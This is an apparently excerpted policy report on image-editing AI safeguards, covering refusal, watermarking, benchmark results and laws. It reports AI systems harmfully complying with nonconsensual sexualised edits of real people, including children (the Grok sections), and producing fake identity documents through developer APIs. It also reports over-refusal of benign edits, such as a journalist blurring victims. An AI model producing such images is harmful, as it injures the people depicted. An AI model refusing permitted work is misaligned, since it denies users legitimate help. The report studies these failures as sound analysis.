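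The services did screen sexual pictures closely. GPT allowed 60.4 percent of edits to the safe pictures in that category and only 14.8 percent of edits to the unsafe ones. In the hate category, it allowed 65.9 percent of edits to safe pictures and 68.1 percent of edits to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the categories differ because developers have had more than a decade to improve software that recognises nudity, whereas hatefulness depends more on context. The result for sexual pictures is encouraging for supporters of refusal, because a mark does least for the victim of a sexualised edit. But the unsafe pictures in this test were already sexual, whereas someone who wants to undress a classmate uploads an ordinary photograph.

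A company's written policy did not reliably predict what its service would allow. GPT allowed 70.4 percent of edits to the unsafe political pictures, although OpenAI's policy explicitly covered political content. Gemini allowed only 34.8 percent, although Google's policy did not address such content.

All four systems used models from 2025, and both Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones, so the percentages may be out of date. The test is still useful for showing which kinds of request are hard to judge.

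### Why the restaurant bill is a hard case

The 85 percent guess lies between GPT's and Gemini's rates for openly harmful edits, but the dishonest diner has no reason to reveal the harm. "Change the total to 142" is an ordinary instruction and a restaurant bill is an ordinary picture, so the closest match in the table is a neutral edit to a safe picture. Gemini blocked 10.6 percent of those and GPT blocked 6.8 percent.

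Suppose that a service refuses 10.6 percent of forgers and, as before, 60 percent of those refused succeed with another tool. Refusal then stops 0.106 × 0.4 = 0.042, or about 4 percent of forgeries, compared with 11 percent for marking. To match marking, the service would have to refuse a share r of forgers such that

0.4r = 0.1134

which gives an r of about 28 percent.

This comparison is rough because the neutral instructions changed the quality, brightness or framing of a picture, never a number on a document, and none of the 11 categories covered forged documents. A service could refuse far more forgers if it banned changes to the totals on receipts, much as OpenAI barred all edits to realistic photographs of children in 2025, but it would also refuse a teacher who needs altered receipts to train auditors.

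A better model cannot tell the teacher and the diner apart, since they send the same picture and the same words. A more lenient filter doesn't improve the trade-off either, because halving the refusal rate halves both the number of honest users refused and the number of forgeries stopped.

A service can do better only if it has other evidence, such as the account's history. One employee in AppZen's data submitted 45 fake receipts. If one account had made them all, one or two a week, its history would look different from that of a teacher preparing a single lesson. But it might resemble that of a company that produces training material, so the service would still need to ask.

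### Honest requests that services block

Yang and colleagues report that Gemini blocked 14.0 percent of benign edits and GPT 11.5 percent. These averages cover neutral edits to safe pictures and harm-reducing edits to all pictures. Both services did worst on unsafe pictures, where they blocked about a fifth of the requests to reduce harm. A journalist who wants to blur the victims in a photograph of an attack could be refused because the photograph is violent, even though the edit would make it safer to publish.

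The services refuse fewer harmless edits to everyday photographs. The researchers also tried the nine instructions on 200 pictures from a general image-editing collection. Gemini blocked 3.6 percent of the benign edits to these pictures and GPT 0.7 percent, compared with about 10.9 and 7.0 percent for the safe pictures in the main test. A harmless picture is evidently more likely to trigger a refusal if its subject resembles something forbidden. Teachers, doctors and reporters work with such subjects more than most people do, so over-refusal probably affects them most.

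OpenAI's 2025 addendum found that its system refused 0.7 percent of permitted requests on prompts meant to reflect real-world use. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If the refusal rate still held and each image came from one request, OpenAI would wrongly refuse about 28 million requests a week. Many of those users presumably reword the request and get their picture a minute later, so this figure is a poor measure of the total harm, which depends on how many give up.

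The refusals can also be hard to understand. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the company's API rejects image requests that always succeed in ChatGPT, even with the moderation setting on "low". The developer had asked for six images and received only a message that the safety system had rejected the request. This is one person's experience, but an honest user cannot tell from an error like that what to change.

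### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI has changed its safeguards since releasing the models tested in EditSafetyBench. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, lists checks on the request, the uploaded picture and the output. The card for Images 2.5, published on 8 September, adds a combined analysis of the picture and the prompt to find malicious edits, which is essentially what Yang and colleagues recommend. This analysis could catch a request to "make this more convincing" when the upload is a forged prescription, but it cannot catch the diner, whose picture and words are harmless even in combination.

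OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. The main version of Images 2.5 made a safe picture in 77.0 percent of cases, and the safeguards blocked another 21.9 percent. An unsafe picture would have reached the user in the remaining 1.09 percent. The figure for the previous version on the same prompts was 1.64 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

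The results for two of the categories show that the low overall rate hides a weakness:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

If every blocked attempt would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, the safeguards stopped 99.4 percent of the unsafe sexual pictures but only 78 percent of the unsafe wrongdoing pictures (10.2 / (10.2 + 2.86)). In EditSafetyBench, services also recognised sexual content best.

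A persistent user can also try again. If each wrongdoing prompt had an independent 2.86 percent chance of success, someone who tried 25 of them would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0286)²⁵ = 0.52

or about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and 25 suspicious requests in a row should attract attention, so this is a reason to monitor accounts as well as individual requests.

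OpenAI does not give a separate result for forged documents, which presumably fall in the wrongdoing category if they break its rules. The test measures how well the system enforces OpenAI's policy, and in 2025 the company defended fake receipts as a legitimate use. If it still permits them, the test counts even a perfect forgery of the restaurant bill as a safe picture. A low failure rate therefore does not show that a service refuses a particular dual-use edit.

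OpenAI followed Images 2.5 with Images 2.6 on 4 November, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the newer version.

Like OpenAI, Google combines refusals with marks. Gemini blocked most openly harmful edits in EditSafetyBench, and its images carry SynthID watermarks. So the companies behind the two largest services in these tests have both concluded that neither safeguard is enough on its own. Their services differ in which edits they refuse, and sometimes depart from the companies' own written rules.

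### Fake identity documents and fake photographs of Epstein

Identity documents seem an easier case for refusal than receipts, because few people have an honest need for a realistic passport in an invented name. In 2025, ChatGPT refused to copy a New Jersey driver's licence for an Axios reporter, but a year later outside testers found that such refusals were uncommon.

Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reports a June 2026 audit by AI or Not, a company that sells AI detection. The company asked 16 image models from 14 suppliers for fake passports, licences and national identity cards from 17 countries, and succeeded in 69 of 75 attempts (92 percent). Five of the models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, made adult identity documents that closely matched real ones in layout, lettering and visible security features.

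AI or Not benefits if banks worry about AI forgeries. Its audit's 75 attempts across 16 models come to fewer than five per model on average, too few to rank them. The documents looked authentic to human reviewers, but they might not fool a document expert or pass a check of a passport's chip. Imperfect microtext would hardly matter, though, because the audit tested whether services would refuse.

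The results also depended on how the testers reached the model. In their consumer apps, ChatGPT and Recraft v4 refused to make identity documents for minors, but both made them when the same request came through their developer APIs. According to Biometric Update, no model refused every request in both the app and the API. A refusal in the app therefore protects against a curious teenager but not against someone who wants to automate the production of fake documents, because that person would use the API.

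A mark could help here because OpenAI now puts SynthID in pictures from both ChatGPT and the API, which includes the route where refusal failed. Biometric Update does not say whether the fake documents carried marks, but those from Google's models should have had SynthID too. If mainstream tools do make most of these documents, banks have more reason to check for watermarks than they would if the services reliably refused. A forger can still photograph the picture on a screen, as Microblink warned, so the checks would mainly catch careless forgers.

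The SynthID watermark that eventually exposed the fake photographs of Jeffrey Epstein with Zohran Mamdani and Mira Nair also shows that a mainstream tool had made or edited them instead of refusing. A refusal would have been better for Mamdani and Nair if the forger had then given up, but if the forger had switched to a tool that doesn't mark its images, fact-checkers would have lost their best evidence.

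### Options between refusing and complying

A service that declines to make the exact picture a user wants can offer a substitute. When ChatGPT refused to copy the driver's licence in 2025, it offered a generic template with a fictional name. This would suit a film-maker who needs a prop or a teacher explaining the parts of a licence. A fictional restaurant bill would also work to train auditors, because they can practise finding a wrong total on any bill.

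A template bill from an invented restaurant is much less useful to a dishonest diner than an altered copy of the real bill. The altered copy matches a real restaurant, date and card payment in everything but the amount, while a clerk can find out with a web search that the invented restaurant doesn't exist. But the template doesn't help people who need to edit a particular document, such as a restaurant owner with a misprinted menu or a family restoring a faded birth certificate.

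Another option is to make the edit and print SPECIMEN across the result. This would stop roughly as many forgers as a refusal would, and the teacher would still get a usable picture. A forger could remove the word with another AI editor, but could also have used that editor to change the total in the first place. This argument fails if the second service refuses to change totals but removes printed words, so services would have to treat the two requests alike. The overprint also needs to cross the total and the names, because a word in the corner can be cropped off without AI.

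The service can also change the request into a safer one. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it generates an image, to rewrite prompts that break the rules. The company compared this mode with the ordinary instant mode on 3,112 adversarial prompts, which it reran in thinking mode to collect enough bad pictures to analyse.

| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
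|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the filters caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures left, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode made far fewer forbidden pictures than instant mode, but the filters missed a larger share of them, probably because the obvious cases were gone. The two modes were therefore almost equally safe. The filters blocked about 21 percent of all pictures in instant mode and 6 percent in thinking mode, so more users of thinking mode received a picture they could use or adapt. The service should tell them what it changed. Otherwise, a user who asks for an accurate picture of a historical atrocity may not notice that the result has been sanitised.

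Finally, a service could reserve some edits for verified professionals, such as fraud trainers and makers of document-checking software. A purpose typed into a chat costs nothing to invent, so the service would have to verify the organisation outside the conversation. Suppose that 70 percent of the honest users who want to alter a bill go through verification, and that 2 percent of forgers get through it too. If the service refuses 85 percent of everyone else, the result is:

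- It refuses about 26 percent of honest users instead of 85 percent.
- It stops about 33 percent of forgeries instead of 34 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why verification is attractive. It gives the service information that distinguishes the teacher from the diner, which a better image filter does not. Applicants have to complete paperwork and give up some privacy, so a schoolteacher who needs one doctored bill on a Sunday evening will probably not apply. Verification makes most sense for edits that few people need but some need often, such as realistic identity documents for testing a bank's software.

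### Open-weight editors and where refused users go

The locally run Qwen model blocked none of the 5,940 requests in EditSafetyBench. The online version, which uses the same model, blocked 6.8 percent of them, including 61.9 percent of the edits to unsafe sexual pictures. The blocks must therefore have come from software that Alibaba put around the model, which isn't included when someone downloads the model. A developer can also train a model itself to refuse, but a user who has downloaded the model can retrain it to comply.

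Price is not much of a barrier. Yang and colleagues ran Qwen on two data-centre graphics processors and estimated that renting them for all 5,940 edits would cost about $85, or 1.4 cents an edit, compared with 1.1 cents for GPT. Setting up Qwen takes some technical skill, which would deter someone altering a single restaurant bill more than a professional forger.

Nobody seems to have followed refused users to see how many move to such tools. It helps to split the question into two parts, because tests can answer one of them. Let t be the share of refused forgers who try another tool, and a the chance that the other tool gives them what they want. The share who succeed elsewhere is then

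e = t × a

The AI or Not audit suggests that a was about 0.92 for identity documents in June 2026, if a refused user picks another tool roughly as the testers did. The 60 percent in the bill example would then require 65 percent of refused forgers to try again. If they all tried again, e would be 92 percent, which is above the 87 percent threshold beyond which marking stops more forgeries than refusal. With e at 92 percent, refusal would stop 0.85 × 0.08, or about 7 percent, of forgeries.

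When a is that high, most refused users can switch to another company's app and don't need an open-weight model. One service's refusals are therefore much more effective when its competitors refuse as well. If all the mainstream services reliably refused an edit, a would depend on how many people can find and use an open-weight editor, and would probably be well below 0.92 for ordinary diners.

The evidence about t is indirect and points in both directions. If AI has created new forgers, as AppZen's figures suggest, some of them would presumably give up once forging became harder. The people in Emburse's survey who faked receipts with their employer's own AI tools also seem to have done what was convenient. But others in that survey had built their own tools. And even without another image editor, refused forgers could use templates, which Inscribe still sees more often than AI fakes.

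An expense-software company could measure displacement fairly directly by comparing the fake receipts it catches before and after a large AI service starts refusing to edit receipts. If fakes with that service's mark fell and other fakes did not rise, that would suggest that forgers gave up, while an equal rise in other fakes would suggest that they switched tools. The company would have to identify fakes without relying on marks, for example by checking receipts against card statements, because otherwise forgers who switched to unmarked tools would seem to have given up.

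Forgers who switch to an open-weight editor avoid the provenance mark, but tests by Fu and colleagues suggest that a forensic detector may find their forgeries more easily. This applies mainly to photographed documents, so switching would raise the risk of detection less for someone forging a PDF bank statement than for a diner altering a photographed bill.

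## Case histories: banknotes, sexualised edits and the laws on both

Makers of copiers and image software faced the question of marking or refusing decades before AI editors existed, and for banknotes they ended up doing both. Controls on sexualised edits in the AI chatbot Grok were much less successful in early 2026, and lawmakers have since written rules that forbid some edits and require marks on others. These cases can show whether a control was practical, how people got around it and what honest users lost. They are less useful for estimating how much harm a control prevented, because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

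### How copiers and Photoshop refuse banknotes

Central banks began to worry about colour copiers and scanners in the early 1990s, and in May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised a system to stop people counterfeiting money with home computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, now made up of 36 central banks and note-printing authorities, developed the system. Fraud Intelligence's *Making money* describes how the central banks sought support from hardware and software companies for a technology that would "interfere with the unauthorised reproduction of banknotes".

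The system depends on a digital watermark in the banknote's artwork, according to the trade publication Currency News. When someone tries to copy a protected note, the equipment or software detects the watermark, stops and alerts the user. Many colour copiers also check for a simpler pattern of small rings, the EURion constellation, which the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed on several currencies in 2002.

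The central bank marks the genuine note, and the tool checks for that mark every time and refuses to copy the note if it finds it. An AI provenance mark goes on the altered picture instead, and it works only if a checker looks for it later.

Adobe built the system into Photoshop CS, released in October 2003, but most of the public learned of it only the following January. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that the central banks gave the industry the code for free and that confidentiality agreements prevented the Federal Reserve from saying how many companies used it. Adobe could not see how the code recognised a banknote. Some artists and designers objected that the block would hinder lawful pictures of money. *Wired* reported in January 2004 that users had already found easy ways around the block.

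The central banks do not say how much counterfeiting the system has prevented. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that overall levels of counterfeit currency remain low, but new security features and more careful shop staff may explain much of this. Other figures suggest that the block did not stop people from using home equipment. Bloomberg reported in 2014, citing US Secret Service figures, that nearly 60 percent of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States the previous year came from inkjet and laser printers, up from less than 1 percent in 1995. Printers became much cheaper and better over the same period, so the share might have been higher without the block.

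*A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a report by the US National Research Council, describes several classes of counterfeiter, from casual users of home-office equipment to professional criminals and states. A block in Photoshop can discourage casual counterfeiters, but professionals with a printing press and their own artwork have little need for it. Similarly, someone who sells forged payslips can make them without ChatGPT.

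The history does show that an industry can keep up a narrow refusal for more than 20 years with little inconvenience to most users. It also shows that refusal works better when several leading companies block the same thing, because a refused user has fewer places to go. By contrast, testers who asked 16 AI models for fake identity documents in 2026 nearly always got them.

### Hidden dots from colour printers

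Copier makers also adopted a mark that doesn't block copying. Many colour laser printers and copiers print a grid of tiny yellow dots, too faint for most people to notice, on every page. In 2004 a Xerox researcher told *PC World* that the company had developed the technique about 20 years earlier to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to counterfeit money. The US Secret Service confirmed that it used the codes in the dots in counterfeiting investigations.

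In 2005, EFF decoded one version of the tracking dots, used by Xerox DocuColor printers. The dots recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, so an investigator could ask the manufacturer or dealer who had bought the machine.

Because the dots appear on all pages, they can help investigate forgeries that no machine would recognise. Dutch police reportedly used such codes in 2004 to investigate a gang that forged train tickets. But no agency appears to have published how many cases the dots solved, and their role is unclear even in famous cases. In 2017 *The Intercept* published a leaked US intelligence document whose dots showed when it was printed. But the FBI said it had found the leaker, Reality Winner, by checking which employees had printed the document, so investigators could have caught her without the dots.

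Unlike most AI marks, a printer's dots also lead to one machine. SynthID on the forged restaurant bill leads only to a company with millions of users. An AI company could put an account number in its watermark, or an identifier that only the company could match to an account. This would make it much easier to catch the dishonest diner if an employer became suspicious, and might deter the diner. But it would equally help a government find whoever made a satirical picture of its leader. The same worry about printers led researchers at the Technical University of Dresden to release software in 2018 that hides a page's dots by adding more.

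### Why a banknote is easier to recognise than a bill

A currency has one or a few issuers, and each denomination has only a handful of designs in circulation. The issuer can add a pattern to every note and give toolmakers the means to detect it. A restaurant bill may come from any of millions of businesses, in any layout, and normally carries nothing that image-editing software could check for.

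The purpose of the copy also matters less with banknotes. Under section 18 of Britain's Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, reproducing any part of a British banknote without permission is an offence, at any size and for any reason. Under section 1, by contrast, making a false document is forgery only if the maker intends somebody to accept it as genuine and act on it to their own or another person's disadvantage. A program can enforce section 18 by examining the image, but to enforce section 1 it would have to know what the user intends.

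Passports and driving licences are closer to banknotes than to receipts because they have official issuers and standard designs. Governments could add a machine-readable pattern to the artwork and ask AI companies to refuse to alter any picture that contains it. However, older documents without the pattern would remain in use for years. The pattern also would not help when a user asks for an invented licence from a written description, because there would be no marked original to detect. The service would need to recognise the finished licence instead.

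An AI editor could also read the signed code on an Austrian receipt and refuse to change the total if the new figure would contradict the code. The diner could cover the code before uploading the receipt, but a clerk who expects a code would then have a reason to ask why it is missing.

### Grok's edits of real people

Grok is an AI chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, many X users began replying to photographs of real people, mostly women, to ask Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the edited images publicly in the same conversation.

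Several groups tried to measure the scale:

- The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.
- *The New York Times* estimated that Grok had posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.
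- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. It put the number that appeared to show children at about 23,000.

The estimates cover different periods and use different definitions of "sexualised", which may explain much of the gap between the last two. CCDH checked a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images and found 101 that appeared to be sexualised images of children. Scaling up gives

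4,600,000 × 101 / 20,000 ≈ 23,000

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes this as "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images. But sampling error alone puts the plausible total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material. Even 19,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days would be an enormous failure for one service.

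X tightened the rules in stages. On 9 January 2026, Grok began telling users of its account on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. This reduced the number of users and left X with payment details for the rest, but did not forbid any particular image. Within a week, X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* also describes location-based blocks in countries where such images are illegal. Such blocks can protect people in Britain from users there, but not from users in countries without such a law.

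Reuters then tested the Grok chatbot. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating edits, often telling Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in a second round later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined the same or very similar requests.

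This is a small test, and the requests were unusually explicit about the lack of consent. But rival systems recognised such requests, which rules out technical impossibility as an excuse for Grok. The first round also shows that X's announcement changed little for people using the chatbot outside the public Grok account.

In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported on a *Wired* investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Guides to evading the restrictions were also circulating publicly. Some of the pictures may have predated the restrictions, so they are better evidence of poor removal than of how often Grok still complied with new requests.

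### What a mark would have changed

People who saw these pictures on X could already tell where they came from, because the Grok account had posted them in reply to visible requests to alter a photograph. The women still had to see the pictures and know that strangers were looking at them, and adding Content Credentials or SynthID would not have changed that.

Once somebody posted a picture outside X, a mark could have helped viewers recognise that it was not a real photograph, and helped other platforms identify it as Grok's and find copies to remove. But by then the picture had already done harm on X. This case fits Kugler and Pace's finding that labelling a pornographic deepfake does not make people consider it less wrongful.

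Provenance did almost nothing for the people shown, but it helped to hold the company responsible. Because the pictures came from an identifiable account, researchers could count them within weeks and regulators knew whom to investigate. If the same pictures had come from thousands of people running open-weight models, nobody could have estimated their number so quickly.

Regulators have been much slower than Grok. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later it called X's new restrictions a welcome development but kept the case open. On 3 February Ofcom explained that, because of limits in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers AI chatbots, it could investigate the sharing of images on X but not their creation in the separate Grok service. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, reports that Ofcom's next step was a provisional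 decision and that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, had opened its own investigation.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act later that month but had not reached a decision by 3 December, according to Vergnolle. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people.

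xAI has meanwhile tried to put the blame on users. As Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports, it sued a man in South Carolina in July for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images, while it faced lawsuits that blamed the company itself. This is the argument that the deceiver is responsible, applied to harm without deception. Punishing users is reasonable, but it is no substitute for prevention when a service produces 190 sexualised pictures a minute.

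### Laws that forbid sexualised edits

The clearest legal response to the Grok episode is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited companies from offering some AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a system if its purpose is to make such material, as with a "nudification" app, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result of using it without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

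The second test fits a general editor such as Grok. An occasional bad picture does not make the whole editor illegal if the company has taken adequate precautions and corrects misuse when it learns of it. The regulation's explanatory text lists possible precautions, including refusal training, prompt and output filters, and ways to detect and report abuse, but it does not list provenance marks. The text calls such images sexual violence, and its test of realism concerns how the person looks, so writing "AI-generated" across an intimate picture would not make it lawful.

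However, the ban does not cover all harmful edits. It covers pictures that show exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of Grok's bikini edits would therefore fall outside it, as would the altered photograph that reportedly led to a killing in Pakistan. X's promise in January went further and included bikinis.

Consent is also a practical problem, because a picture of a woman in a swimsuit may come from a legitimate clothes-fitting app. Under the regulation, companies whose systems are intended to make intimate images are expected to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

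The law in England and Wales targets individuals. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been an offence since January 2024, and making or requesting one has also been an offence since 6 February 2026. The law treats intimate parts covered only by underwear as exposed, so it applies to some pictures that the European ban does not. In January the government also confirmed plans to ban nudification tools, but Burton notes in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* that this raised the question of whether the ban would cover a general tool like Grok.

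The US Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not forbid making the images, so an AI editor that produces one for a user does not break this law unless it also publishes the result.

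The act may also allow a label to serve as a defence. It defines a digital forgery as a picture that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one. A defendant could argue that a large "AI-generated" label makes the picture distinguishable. This would be perverse, because the label would protect the publisher more than the person shown.

### Laws that require a mark

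Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to make their output detectable through machine-readable marks, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to label them visibly. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to add their marks, the same day the ban on intimate images took effect.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list fraud among the dangers these rules should reduce. But the duty to label deepfakes does not cover purely personal, non-professional use, and a diner willing to defraud an employer will not label the image anyway. Only the AI company's hidden mark therefore matters for the restaurant bill. Article 50 exempts standard editing and edits that do not substantially alter the picture or its meaning,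 but changing 42 to 142 should still require a mark because the extra digit clearly alters the bill's meaning.

The law firm William Fry says that technical enhancement falls under the exemption. This could make marks more informative if companies used it. In the earlier example of a million receipts, 3,150 forgeries and 19,900 honest clean-ups carried marks. If editors stopped marking half of the clean-ups, the forged share of marked receipts would rise from 14 percent to

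3,150 / (3,150 + 9,950) = 0.24

or 24 percent. The risk is that a forger would find a way to present a changed total as a clean-up. A company may also find it simpler to mark everything.

The voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with Article 50. IPTC says the code calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and the law firm Slaughter and May explains that multiple layers of marking are required because no single technique is enough. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. xAI must still obey Article 50, but it will have to show by other means that its marks are adequate.

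California's AI Transparency Act requires generators with more than a million monthly users to disclose that their images are AI-made, but it does not forbid any edit. Since 2 August 2026, under amendments passed in October 2025, they have had to put a hidden disclosure in their images, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must include the company's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must read provenance data and show it to users.

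China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI content that could confuse the public and hidden labels in the metadata of AI files. Platforms must check for the hidden labels. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the service must explain the user's own duty to label it and keep a record for at least six months. As with the printer's yellow dots, an investigator may be able to learn who made a picture even if viewers cannot. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. Other Chinese rules forbid illegal uses of AI media and, since 2023, have required face-editing services to tell users to obtain consent from the person whose face is being edited.

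### India's ban on false documents

India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, come closest to the question of the restaurant bill because they divide AI edits into ones to prevent and ones to mark. A service that lets people make synthetic media must take reasonable technical measures against four kinds:

- child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and other obscene content
- false documents and false electronic records
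- content about making or obtaining explosives and weapons
- deceptive depictions of real people or events

India bars false documents outright, so marking one would not satisfy the rule. Other lifelike AI content needs a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. A service that knowingly ignores these duties can lose its protection from liability for what users do.

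The rules exempt good-faith work on documents and training materials, as long as the result is not a false document. They do not define "false document", but in Indian criminal law making one requires a dishonest or fraudulent purpose. If the same meaning applies here, the rules forbid the diner's bill and allow the teacher's identical copy. That is the right distinction, but it depends on the user's purpose, which the editor cannot detect. A cautious company would refuse both requests. A more permissive one would argue that "reasonable" measures require refusal only when the user reveals the fraud, which would stop few diners.

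The table compares the main laws.

| Law | What it forbids | What needs only a mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, if that is their purpose or safeguards are inadequate | Other AI images, except after minor or standard edits; deepfakes also need a visible label | Marking since 2 August 2026; ban, and marking by older systems, since 2 December 2026 |
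| India's 2026 rules | Letting users make intimate or abusive images, false documents, weapons content and deceptive depictions, without reasonable measures to prevent it | Other lifelike AI content | Since 20 February 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Maliciously removing or forging labels | AI-generated content | Since 1 September 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing non-consensual intimate images | Nothing | Crime since May 2025; removal duty since 19 May 2026 |
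| California's AI Transparency Act | No particular edit | Images, video and audio from large AI services | Since 2 August 2026; platforms from 1 January 2027 |
| England and Wales | Making or sharing non-consensual intimate images; forging documents with intent to deceive | Nothing | Forgery law since 1981; sharing images since 2024; making them since February 2026 |

The laws are most alike on intimate images, where four of the six go beyond marking. Only India's rules require an AI service to prevent forged documents as such. Under English law, the diner can be punished for forging the bill, but the editor is free to help someone whose purpose it does not know.

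None of these marking rules requires an employer, insurer or bank to look for a mark. Yet in the restaurant-bill example, having every checker look for one helped far more than marking every forgery.
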